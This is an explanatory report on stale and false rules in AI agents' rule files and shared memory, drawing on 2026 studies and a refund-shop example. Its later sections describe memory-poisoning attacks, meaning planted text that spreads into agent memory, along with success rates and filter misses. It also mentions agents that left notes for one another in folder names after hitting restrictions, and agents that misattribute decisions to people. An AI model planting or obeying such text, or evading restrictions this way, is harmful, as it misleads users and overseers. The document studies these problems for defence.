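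Rule files usually change when a person edits them. A memory store can take in new information every day, so an agent might be able to tell from later notes that an old one is out of date. Two benchmarks from May 2026 tested this ability in simulated conversations between a personal assistant and its user.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly overall, but its score varied greatly with the form of the question. The table also separates new information about the same fact, such as a lease in another city, from information that undermines an old fact indirectly, such as the broken leg.

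| Form of the question | Example | Same fact changed | Indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | Plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily | 30% | 14% |
| Mentions neither fact | Suggest a way to commute this week | 71% | 55% |

A stale rule works much like a question that assumes the old fact. An agent that would correctly answer "Does the payment interface still take cents?" may still go wrong when told to convert the refund to cents. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. But they may not, because in October Claude Code recognised the conflict nearly every time and usually followed the old rule anyway.

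Adding a memory system helped little. Of the five existing systems that Chao and colleagues tested, four scored below 10% and the best scored 17.8%. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model that scored 8.7% without a memory system. In the best system, a search found the new information in 77.5% of cases for the first two kinds of question. The problem arose earlier, when the system stored that information. It often had the old entry in view at that point, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory.

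Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that determines which old entries are still valid whenever new information arrives. With the same small model, it scored 68.0%. It scored lowest, at 32% and 43%, on requests that mentioned neither fact. Many of the shop's refund requests would be like this, because customers don't mention units.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on the long histories of 12 simulated users. When a fact had really changed, the systems gave the current answer 12% to 50% of the time. LangMem, the most accurate, had the right entry among its top three search results in 78% of cases but answered correctly in only 50%.

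The benchmark also included false contradictions, in which a later remark conflicts with a fact that hasn't changed. No system recognised more than about 25% of these conflicts. LangMem, which did best on real changes, gave the right answer only 19% of the time, which tied for the lowest score.

*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a field report from a two-person calligraphy company with about a dozen AI roles, describes a similar problem. The company had corrected a fact in three places, but an agent still followed an old status note because that note was also loaded.

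The shop can't safely trust the newest entry every time. A note that the interface takes dollars could come from the payment company's announcement of version 4, or from an agent that misread a failed payment while version 3 was still in use. The two notes might have the same wording, so the shop can tell them apart only by checking where each one came from or by checking the interface itself.

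## Finding and retiring out-of-date rules

When the payment company announces version 4, someone at the shop has to find every rule, check and test that assumes cents, then correct or retire it. The refund rule is an easy case because its record lists the interface version it depends on. Most rules have no such record, and people seldom delete them.

### Why rules pile up

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of rule files in 1,867 public GitHub repositories. The average file grew by 226% over its lifetime, more than tripling its number of instructions.

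When instructions do disappear, about two thirds of the time it is in a commit that removes at least three quarters of the file. In 52 files with a long enough history to compare, the first such rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%. The files then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. Some of that growth undid the rewrite. Rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that people later added back.

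The older an instruction gets, the less likely people are to delete it individually. If people removed instructions as they went out of date, the opposite should happen. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why an instruction is there. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one is risky for anyone who doesn't know what it prevents.

Testing can't fully replace the missing reason for a rule, because rules overlap. Suppose two rules both stop agents from paying in the wrong unit. Removing only one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both brings the failure back. Checking for every such combination among 20 rules would require testing $2^{20}$ versions of the file, which is more than a million.

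### How forgotten reasons make a file grow

Chakrabarti turns this explanation into a model. Let a be an instruction's age, counted in commits to its file. Someone deletes it only if they still know its reason and can see that it is surplus, so the chance of deletion at age a is roughly

$$h(a) \approx e^{-ba} \cdot s(a)$$

The first factor is the chance that the reason is still known, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is surplus. The fitted value of b is 0.222, so the chance of knowing the reason halves every 3.1 commits ($\ln 2 / b$). With s fixed at its fitted value of 0.072, the chance of deletion is 5.8% at the first commit after the instruction was added, 0.8% at the tenth and less than 0.1% at the twentieth.

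These chances shrink so quickly that they never add up to certain deletion. The share of instructions that nobody ever deletes individually is

$$S_\infty = \prod_{a=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - s\,e^{-ba}\right) \approx 0.745$$

74.5% of all instructions stay until someone rewrites the file. Suppose a team adds five rules with every commit and never rewrites the file. If people always remembered the reasons for the rules, each rule's chance of being deleted at a given commit would stay at 7.2%, and the file would stop growing at about 69 rules ($5 / 0.072$).

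| Commits | Rules if reasons are forgotten | Rules if reasons are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 192 | 68 |
| 100 | 378 | 69 |
| 200 | 751 | 69 |

The model fits the data better than the four other curves that Chakrabarti tried, but the decline in deletions as rules age doesn't prove that people forget. Suppose a quarter of new rules are mistakes that people remove at a steady rate, and people keep the rest because they are useful. Deletions would become rarer with age in nearly the same way, without any forgetting. None of the five curves represents this possibility. Forgetting does better fit the finding that authors delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people do.

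### Keeping the reason with the rule

In another experiment by Chakrabarti, one model wrote short texts that had to meet two or three hidden requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences. A second model, the maintainer, kept a list of instructions for the writer and received only vague complaints, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". Each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. In one version, maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction to record their reasons for their successors. The harness removed these comments before the writer saw the list.

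After 51 rounds of 184 such tasks, the lists without comments averaged 6.6 instructions. The original tasks had needed 2.2, so the excess was 211.3%. With comments, the excess was 1.4%. The texts met 44.0% of the hidden requirements in both cases, though the original instructions would have met 85.6%. Comments therefore kept the lists short but didn't help the maintainers find the right instructions.

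The content of the comments mattered. Each one recorded the failure behind the instruction, a guess about the requirement, and an observation that would prove the guess wrong. In a shorter test, free-form notes lost almost all of the benefit. When maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks, their lists were just as short, but the share of requirements the texts met was 5.1 percentage points lower, so a short rule file is not in itself a sign of good maintenance.

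The experiment was artificial. It had few requirements, which never changed, gave feedback every round, and included no rarely needed rules or model upgrades. Chakrabarti also tried one round of pruning on 11 real rule files, using comments that a model reconstructed from each project's history.

| Version of the rule file | Average number of instructions | Share of relevant instructions met |
|---|---|---|
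| Original | 111 | 42.1% |
| The project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92 | 44.2% |

Only 0.9% of the instructions in the GitHub data gave a reason. The refund rule's record includes one, but based on the experiment, it may help to add an observation that would show the rule is wrong, such as "the interface returns a $40 charge as 40".

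### Six weeks of rules in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study shows rules accumulating day by day. For six weeks in September and October 2026, three agent tools edited one person's private repository of job applications, language notes and deadlines. The main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that capped its size, and the file shrank to 1,927 words the same day. But the rules moved into skills and the rule files of individual folders, and the total amount of rule text kept growing for another four days. A manual clean-up then cut it by 32%, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

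The automatic checks and scripts had costs of their own:

- A guard against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one. It also had a gap that let through a destructive Git command written in a slightly different way.
- A background program was meant to stop agents from editing old copies of files. It kept pulling in changes while agents were working, and some of these updates caused conflicts.
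- An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then repeated it in the log entry about the removal, where the secret scanner didn't look.

The same guard blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared Git history, so these problems justify repairing the guard rather than removing it.

Of the 118 failures in the ledger, 39 came back in some form after the fix and 8 did not. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the fix was less than a week old when the study ended. Stale documentation was especially persistent. Each new check stopped one form, but another appeared within one to nine days.

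### Searching for rules that are no longer true

Once a month, a model audits this repository by comparing its documentation with the files and the Git history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the audit on an old copy with 47 known stale statements and 20 planted errors. Three models each ran the audit three times.

| Model | Real stale statements found per run | Planted errors found per run |
|---|---|---|
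| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

Repeating the audit helped somewhat. Together, the three Sonnet runs found 30 of the 47 statements, but all nine runs missed the same 12. At least 93% of the problems reported in each run were real, so reviewers would waste little time on false reports. Even the 50% is probably too high, because an earlier audit of the same kind had found 22 of the 47. A company that tested its audit only on planted errors would overrate it much more.

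The audits did best when another file contradicted the error. Every run found all three planted errors in job schedules, but the audits caught wrong descriptions of a script's behaviour only 6 times out of 18. The outdated refund rule would be even harder to catch, since no file at the shop records that the payment company has changed its unit.

PostHog's *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md* describes a rule that went out of date. PostHog, which makes analytics software, told its agents that all code changes had to go through a merge queue, which tests changes in order before adding them to the codebase. The team later paused the queue but forgot to update the rule. Agents had the wrong instruction for 21 hours, and one engineer's change was stuck for 10 of them. The queue's state was a setting on GitHub, so an audit of the repository's files couldn't have found the error.

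The right way to look for a stale rule therefore depends on where the fact behind it can be checked:

| The rule depends on | How to notice a change |
|---|---|
| A file, function or command | Search the code for its name after every change |
| A count or list | Compare it with the files in an automatic check |
| How a program behaves | Run a model audit several times and combine the findings |
| A document | Store a hash of the document and compare it regularly |
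| An outside service | Test the service itself |

Treude and Baltes point out that the name search needs only Git's ordinary search command and can run automatically whenever the code changes. The hash comes from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which stores one with a set of notes so that any change to the source material is visible. The hash shows that a document has changed, but someone still has to read the document to see whether the change matters.

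If the payment company has a test system, the shop could check the refund rule every morning by creating a $40 charge there and looking it up. If the amount comes back as 4000, the interface still uses cents. If it comes back as 40, the shop should stop refunds until someone has looked into it.

### Correcting a rule or deleting it

The shop can't count on its agents to fix a stale rule they come across. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports 732 runs of Claude Code on bug fixes in three real projects. Each project's rule file contained a line with a path that had since moved. The researchers kept, removed or corrected that line, then counted the runs in which the agent used the old path.

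| Outdated line | Left in place | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the tasks needed the code location, so that line did no harm. Agents given the old test command still fixed nearly every bug, but in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests but looked like a success.

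None of the 732 runs changed a rule file. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 mentioned the problem in the final reply, and none suggested correcting the line. Nobody had asked the agents to maintain the documentation, so a standing instruction to report such problems might help. People had missed the outdated lines too, leaving them in the three files through 2, 13 and 4 later edits.

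Deleting the line worked less well than correcting it. In the 20 runs that used the old path after the line was deleted, the agents had guessed the folder from the structure of the code. For the test command, Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls whether the line was stale or missing, but 5.8 when it was correct.

Sending 40 would be right again under version 4 of the payment interface, but a newer model might guess cents, so the shop should replace the refund rule with one that gives the new unit.

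### Replaying old failures without their fixes

A rule can also become unnecessary while it is still true, because a newer model no longer makes the mistake it was written to prevent. To test for this, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without it.

| Old failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix | Did the replay test the fix? |
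|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partly, since a written ban applied in both conditions |
| Destroying unsaved notes with a Git command | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, because no agent tried the command |
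| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined | Declined | No |

The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. In three of the four scenarios that the agent completed, the failure didn't return without its fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons may remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped, and recommends recording the model version that made each lesson necessary and setting a date to retest it.

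The evidence is suggestive at most. The failure rate could still be high after three runs without a failure, and all the data come from one user, who also wrote most of the fixes and chose the scenarios. The original failures happened with other models and tools, and a reconstructed request may lack whatever triggered the mistake. Only the reversed decision is evidence that a written rule has become unnecessary.

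An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a different problem, because it still made the mistake and the written rule made no difference in these runs. It overestimated the time in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it.

### What a removal test has to show

*Beyond Gain* (2026) is about exactly this distinction. It argues that a company should retire a skill only after showing that the model can do the work without it. A small difference between runs with and without the skill isn't enough, because the model may do badly in both. The same reasoning applies to rules:

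| Result with the rule | Result without it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Consider retiring it |
| Good | Bad | Keep it |
| Bad | Bad | Rewrite it or use an automatic check |
| Bad | Good | Correct or remove it |

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes an open-source tool that tests rules and skills in Claude Code before deleting them. The user is meant to run it every month and after every change of model. It takes out one item at a time and runs each relevant task three times with the item and three times without it. It deletes the item only if four conditions hold:

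- The item came into use in at least one run. For a skill, this means that the agent opened it.
- Removing it cost fewer than two successful runs in total, after subtracting any gains.
- No task lost more than one of its three successes.
- No task that had succeeded every time lost any.

If an item was never used during the test, the test can't justify deleting it. A skill for something that happens twice a year looks useless for the rest of the year. Cortex moves deleted items to an archive and tests the next item without them. Testing this way also helps with overlapping rules, since the second rule will look necessary once the first is gone.

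In Giampieri's experiment on a small project built for the study, Cortex learned four items while working with Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept all four after testing them with Haiku, but classified two as removable after testing them with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. One was a rule about handling money, and Sonnet 5 passed every new money task without it. The case for removing the other is less certain, because it still appeared to help on some new tasks.

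Cortex also gave the expected verdict on only two of four items that Giampieri had planted to test it. It kept one useless skill, which no agent had opened during the test, because two tasks happened to do worse without it. The strict conditions make this kind of error likely. Suppose ten tasks each succeed 95% of the time with or without a rule. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in all three runs with the rule and fails at least once without it is

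$$1 - \left(1 - 0.95^3(1 - 0.95^3)\right)^{10} \approx 0.73$$

Cortex would therefore keep this useless rule at least 73% of the time. Rerunning the tasks that got worse would avoid many of these errors. Cortex does this when it tests a new rule but not when it removes an old one.

After removing many items, maintainers need to run a final test of the whole harness. In *SHarP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of four harnesses one at a time, then used the results to remove parts in groups. The OpenHands agent answered 29.4% of a set of research questions correctly at first, 35.0% with 24 of its 27 removable parts gone, and 14.4% with all 27 gone. The 35.0% may partly reflect luck because it is the best of several versions, but the later fall is large.

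### Rules against rare and severe harm

Some rules matter only when an agent should stop, such as the shop's note to pass a refund request to a person if the customer wants the money on a different card. If every test refund goes to the original card, the agents will do equally well with or without the note.

*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) calls this the support gap. Its example is a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. If everyone in the tests has already consented, deleting the consent rule doesn't change how many tasks the agent completes, and the tests don't show what the agent would do when someone hasn't consented. The shop's refusal cases should therefore include a customer who asks for a different card.

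Even with the right cases, a few clean runs are weak evidence about a rare failure, and the cost of being wrong may be far greater than the benefit of a shorter file. Suppose a rule prevents an overpayment of $3,960 and adds $5 a month to the cost of running the agents. At 3,000 refunds a month, removing it saves money only if the chance of that overpayment without the rule is below

$$p = \frac{5}{3{,}000 \times 3{,}960} \approx 0.0000004$$

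That is one in about 2.4 million refunds. The shop would need roughly seven million clean runs to show this with 95% confidence, so replays can't realistically justify removing such a rule. The shop could instead retire the rule if the dangerous action became impossible, the agents lost permission to take it, or a tested automatic check covered the same failure. Chakrabarti likewise recommends excluding safety-relevant instructions from automated deletion and involving a person in the rest.

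### A procedure for retiring rules

PostHog suggests deleting any line if you can't name the failure it prevents, and reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends deleting the whole rule file every six months. Deleting rules this way may work for general coding advice that newer models no longer need. It is risky for lessons from incidents, because few rules record their reasons, and a rule may still be needed after its reason is forgotten. It is much safer to follow PostHog's other suggestion, which is to save the request behind each mistake and rerun it whenever the rules change.

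A more careful procedure would be:

1. **Start a review when something changes.** Review a rule when the model, the tool or the policy behind it changes, or when an agent follows it and gets a bad result. Check a few doubtful rules every month as well.
2. **Check the facts.** If the rule is false, correct it immediately. If nobody knows the correct version yet, suspend the rule and any risky action that depends on it.
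3. **Find the reason.** Look in the rule's record, then in the Git history and old incident reports. If the reason is still missing, treat the rule as untested, not as useless.
4. **Separate out the rules against severe harm.** Retire these only after a change in the facts or once another safeguard has passed its own tests, and have a person approve it.
5. **Replay the old failure with and without the rule.** Use the current model and set the computer's clock to the date of the incident. Confirm that the agent loaded the rule and that the situation it covers came up.
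6. **Run other tasks without the rule.** Repeat any that get worse. If several rules are going, test the harness once more with all of them gone.
7. **Switch the rule off and keep its record.** *SkillCycle* (2026) does this by marking a rule as inactive and leaving its text unchanged in an archive. Add the date, the model version, the test results and the name of the person who decided.
8. **Keep the replay case.** If the failure returns with a later model, restore the rule. A rule that a strong model doesn't need may become necessary again if the company switches to a cheaper one.

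When the shop adopts a new model, it should run the replay but probably keep the refund rule, because the model still has to be told which unit this shop's interface uses. On the day of the move to version 4, the shop should pause refunds, publish a corrected version of the rule that gives the unit as dollars, and make the same change in the payment check and the test cases. It should then restart every session that loaded the old text and have a person check the first few payments.

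## Wrong and planted lessons in shared memory

The refund rule was right until the payment company changed its unit, but other lessons are wrong from the start. Suppose a $600 refund fails because the customer's card has expired, and the agent saves the note "The payment interface rejects refunds over $500" in the memory that all refund agents share. The interface has never had such a limit, but later agents read the note and offer store credit for larger orders.

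A note that was never true may have misled every agent that read it, and the shop has no earlier, correct version to restore. The payment records won't show the harm, because it consists of refunds that the agents never sent. A rule that expired because of a change of unit is easier to repair, since the shop needs to review only the payments made after the change.

| Kind of false lesson | Example | How the shop could find out |
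|---|---|---|
| Mistaken diagnosis | "The interface rejects refunds over $500" | Look for larger refunds that went through |
| Guess recorded as fact | "Yen amounts need multiplying by 100 too" | Check the payment company's documentation |
| False attribution | "The head of payments decided that refunds under $100 need no approval" | Ask the head of payments |
| Planted text | A note that waives approval for one customer, taken from that customer's own message | Trace the note to its source |

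An entry can belong to more than one kind, or be both planted and expired. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. An agent saves the procedure without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. An attacker wrote the document in this example, but an agent could also drop the date from an honest supplier's notice.

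### A decision that nobody made

Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes a false attribution. Philip Ward runs a group of agents that share a store of documents. While reading one agent's reasoning as it worked, Ward saw a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had recorded the decision as Ward's. Ward stopped the current agent and had it correct the document.

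This has happened to Ward a few times, and no alert or check caught it. Ward doesn't suspect an attacker. Models often describe joint work with phrases such as "we decided" or "you approved", and a later agent can take such a phrase as a record of a real decision. Ward also finds that agents stop questioning a decision once it carries a person's name, even if it is clearly bad. One person's experience can't show how common the problem is, but it fits the tests in which coding agents followed an outdated rule file even though the code in front of them contradicted it.

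The shop could require every entry about a person's decision to link to the message or approval in which that person made it. The harness should also fill in the author field from the session or login used to write the entry. An agent could still write "the head of payments decided", but the record would name the agent's session as the author, and readers would see from the missing link that the decision is unconfirmed.

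### How one entry becomes many

A false note on one of the shop's five machines affects about a fifth of the refunds, while one in a shared store exposes all of them. At 3,000 refunds a month, agents would read the note about 700 times in a week. If agents save a new note in one run out of 50, the store would gain about 14 notes that week from agents that had the false one in their context. One of these might be "Offer store credit for large orders", which mentions neither the interface nor $500.

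In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread using planted text. They ran 93 series of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with each of five memory systems. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, encountered the planted text once, in the first session, then continued with ordinary work.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which planted text came back | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Share of the returns that included a copy |
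|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 38% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 18% |

A copy here means an entry that the system wrote or rewrote after the first session, for example when the agent acted on the text and then saved a record of its work. Once a copy existed, deleting only the original would have left the text in memory. Deleting the original right after the first session would probably have prevented many of the copies. An honest mistake may spread less than planted text because nobody worded it to influence later agents.

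An error can go unnoticed even when more agents read the material. Zhao (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, gave agents legal documents that contained conflicting facts. A single agent found both halves of a conflict in 50.2% of cases and recognised the conflict in 16.2%. When a lead agent had to delegate the reading to others, the group found both halves more often (68.7%) but recognised the conflict less often (13.2%), and the agents doing the reading often failed to pass on both facts. The group recognised conflicts more often when one of these agents had read both facts, so the shop should give one reviewer both the disputed note and the payment records.

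### Tencent's Team Memory

Tencent launched Team Memory, a shared memory for AI agents, before it had a settled way to correct that memory. The feature turns a team's conversations, procedures, documents and code into items that different agents can load. It is part of TencentDB Agent Memory, an open-source project whose version 2.0.0 came out on 3 August 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0*.

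*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes detailed controls on who can read a memory item. An item can be private, open to the team, restricted to certain users, roles or agents, or assigned to one agent. New items are private until someone shares them, and procedures go through review before sharing. Each item has an owner, versions and a status. But Kerner found no documented process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already used, or for settling a disagreement between two agents' memories.

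Developers raised the same objection within hours of the launch. One, Blake Murphy, wrote that "a wrong fact written once now propagates to every teammate's agent". Another asked which agent's memory takes precedence when two agents record contradictory facts about the same code.

Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), a press release from 13 August, adds that users can see each item's source and usage history. Those records would help a team find the agents that had used a wrong fact, but the release doesn't describe what the team should do next. IT168's *腾讯云：Agent创建的数据库活跃实例突破100万* (2026), which reports that the project had more than 30,000 stars by 30 October, doesn't mention a correction process either. Both reports could easily omit a technical feature, so Tencent may have added a correction process since the launch. A team should ask about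 this before adopting Team Memory.

### How often planted text works

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful text into an agent's memory. Researchers have studied it since at least 2024. Early studies often made strong assumptions about how the text got there, while in many newer ones the agent picks it up during ordinary work. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its top ten for agentic applications. The list shows that security specialists take the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

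Chen and colleagues tested 310 planted instructions in 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the instruction stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, reappeared during a later task in 76.1%, influenced the agent's decisions in 53.7% and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. The rate of harmful results ranged from 34% to 65% across combinations, and no memory system was the safest with every harness and model.

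These rates assume that the attacker's text has already reached the agent, so they don't measure a given company's chance of suffering such an attack. The tests also used small memories. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, agents acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one system they never did. With the worst-affected system, the text still caused at least one harmful action in 45% of the runs. Even a low rate per task can therefore matter to a shop whose agents handle 100 refunds a day.

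### Limiting who can write and what agents trust

The simplest defence is to let many agents read the shared rules and very few write them. The shop already keeps its approved refund rule in a read-only store. Read permissions like Team Memory's protect confidential information, but they don't stop an authorised writer from saving something false.

DevToCash's *Incident Memory for On-Call AI Agents* (2026) applies this separation to agents that diagnose computer outages. The agent gets one memory tool, which can search past incidents but can't add any. Each record briefly describes the symptoms, the cause, the fix and the evidence that the fix worked. It also gives the source incident, a confidence level and the date someone last confirmed the record. It leaves out log excerpts and chat transcripts because an attacker may have written part of them.

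The search ranks records by

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{confidence} \times 0.5^{d/180}$$

where d is the number of days since anyone last confirmed the record. An unconfirmed mistake therefore fades, losing half its weight every 180 days. But the formula can also favour a new guess over an old, well-tested lesson. If both match the symptoms equally well, a guess from today with a confidence of 0.3 beats a lesson with a confidence of 0.9 that someone last confirmed 360 days ago ($0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$). The shop should therefore keep guesses out of the ranking until someone has checked them.

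That calls for quarantine, where a new entry exists but ordinary agents can't load it. The shop could assign each entry's starting status by its source:

| Source of the entry | Starting status | What agents may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A change that went through the shop's review | Approved | Follow it |
| An agent's conclusion from payment records | Unconfirmed | Use it as a lead and check it before acting |
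| Anything that rests on a customer's message or a web page | Quarantined | Nothing until someone has reviewed it |

An entry that combines several sources should get the lowest status among them. Otherwise, an automatic process that merges notes could combine a customer's claim with an approved rule and give the result the rule's authority. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, lists resistance to this as a requirement, but none of its tests covers it yet.

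Agents should also treat recalled notes as evidence to check. Results from the DevToCash search tool carry a reminder that past incidents are "hypotheses to CHECK against live metrics, not answers". An agent that checked its notes this way in the $500 case would try the refund, or look for a larger one that had succeeded, before offering store credit. A reminder isn't enough by itself, because a similar instruction only partly reduced the unsafe choices in Shao and colleagues' test. The harness should also deliver recalled notes as tool output, which models learn to rank below instructions, and keep instructions for approved rules. The refund rule has to stay an instruction, because the agent can't safely test the unit on a customer's payment.

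### What HEAMS found about filters

Goel and colleagues tested filters at two points. A retention policy determines whether the memory keeps a new entry, and a recall policy determines whether an agent sees a stored one. Both are written policies that a language model compares with the entry. The researchers put 360 attacks of six types into MilaMem, their prototype memory system, and counted the answers that the planted entry didn't influence.

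| Filters | Attacks resisted | Resisted in the worst type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Retention only | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Recall only | 82.2% | 65.0% |
| Both | 88.6% | 68.3% |

Either filter alone blocked many attacks, but adding the second blocked few more. With both in place, 41 of the 360 attacks still worked. If the filters' misses had been independent, only about 16 would have worked. The filters probably miss many of the same entries, because both use a language model to judge whether a plausible sentence is malicious. A different kind of second filter, such as a program that checks each entry's source, might block more.

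The resistance score doesn't count good entries that the filters rejected, but a separate test gives an idea of how many could be lost. With a policy that banned one category of personal facts, such as health information, MilaMem returned at most 15.6% of the banned facts instead of all of them, but it also lost 15.5% of the permitted ones. In a privacy test, a recall policy cut the share of tasks in which the agent revealed something it shouldn't from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. The shop should quarantine suspicious entries where a person can still find them, because a filter that loses 15% of its incident lessons wouldn't be worth using.

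It is also unclear how well these results apply to shared memory. The researchers tested the filters on only one memory system, and every test involved a single user in a chat, not an organisation or a team of agents. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers had not compared its scores with those of human judges.

### Why deleting the entry is not enough

Suppose someone at the shop finds and deletes the $500 note. Agents that loaded it that morning still have it in their context. The note about store credit is still in shared memory. Customers who were owed refunds still don't have them, and the trace of the failed $600 refund could lead the next automatic review to the same wrong conclusion.

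Asking an agent to delete an entry may not remove it. Goel and colleagues had users ask agents in ordinary language to forget a fact. MilaMem, the best of the five systems, did so in 47% of cases, Letta in 19%, and the other three in none. The poor results come partly from how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for example, can delete an entry by its identifier, but the test didn't give agents that function. The shop should have a person or a program delete the entry directly, then search for it to check that it is gone.

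Ward describes a more persistent case from an August 2026 OpenAI incident report. Agents that had run into restrictions began leaving notes for other agents in a shared file store. After a clean-up removed the files, the notes reappeared in folder names.

A clean-up can also remove too much. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their own memory without telling them which entry was bad. The agents removed or neutralised the planted instruction in 86.3% of cases, but also kept all the necessary memory in only 56.1%. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), agents succeeded in 93% of cases in the OpenClaw harness and 24% in the Hermes harness.

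*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a recovery test that combines these concerns in one score:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{2 \cdot E \cdot U}{E + U} \times R$$

E is the share of planted entries removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, and R measures how well the planted entries stay gone. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. A clean-up that removes 90% of the planted entries, keeps 60% of the useful memory and has an R of 0.8 scores 0.58.

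The test used 30 planted entries of five kinds. Provenance records helped recovery most, and rollback also worked. Agent Memory Guard, a content scanner from OWASP, scored 0.036. It looks for signs of known attacks and leaked secrets, and a plausible false statement contains neither. When a planted instruction was inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without destroying the true part. *memorywire* quarantines such entries so that a person can separate the instruction from the true part.

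### A correction procedure

Research offers less guidance on repairing memory than on building it. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. The individual steps below follow from the evidence, but the tests above don't cover the whole sequence:

1. Freeze the entry. Stop agents from loading or changing it, but keep its text and history as evidence. Pause any automatic process that merges notes, restart the sessions that loaded the entry, and suspend risky actions that depend on it.
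2. List the runs that read it, starting with the first version that contained the error. If the harness didn't record which entries each run loaded, include every run that had access.
3. Find the entries and actions that rest on it. Look at what those runs wrote and did, then at the runs that read those new entries, and continue until nothing new turns up.
4. Restore the affected entries. Go back to the last good version of any entry that the false one changed. Withdraw new entries that have no support of their own, and keep those that other evidence confirms.
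5. Notify the people affected. For the shop, these are the customers who didn't get their refunds, the support staff who repeated the false limit, any team that copied the note, and anyone whose name was wrongly on the decision.
6. Add a test that would have exposed the error, and another to confirm that the clean-up left the useful entries in place.

The search in step 3 is a calculation that a program can do. If $E_0$ contains only the false entry, R(E) is the set of runs that loaded anything in E, and W is the set of entries those runs later wrote or changed, then

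$$E_{k+1} = E_k \cup W(R(E_k))$$

The search ends when $E_{k+1} = E_k$. If the records are complete, it finds every entry that could depend on the false one, but it also finds many that don't depend on it. For example, an agent that loaded the $500 note while refunding a $20 mug may have saved a good tip about slow searches. A person or a second model has to read each result and check whether it would still be true without the note. The shop should start with the runs in which a customer was owed more than $500, because those are the most likely to have done harm.

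In this case, the shop would find the store-credit note, withdraw it and send the refunds it owed customers. The new tests would be a $600 refund to a valid card, which should go through, and another to an expired card, for which the agent should ask for other payment details. The shop should also replace the false note with a correction: "Refunds over $500 work. The failure on the $600 refund came from an expired card." The next agent that meets the same error will then have the right explanation, and an automatic review of the old traces will be less likely to produce the false limit again.

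## Who approves, owns and audits the rules

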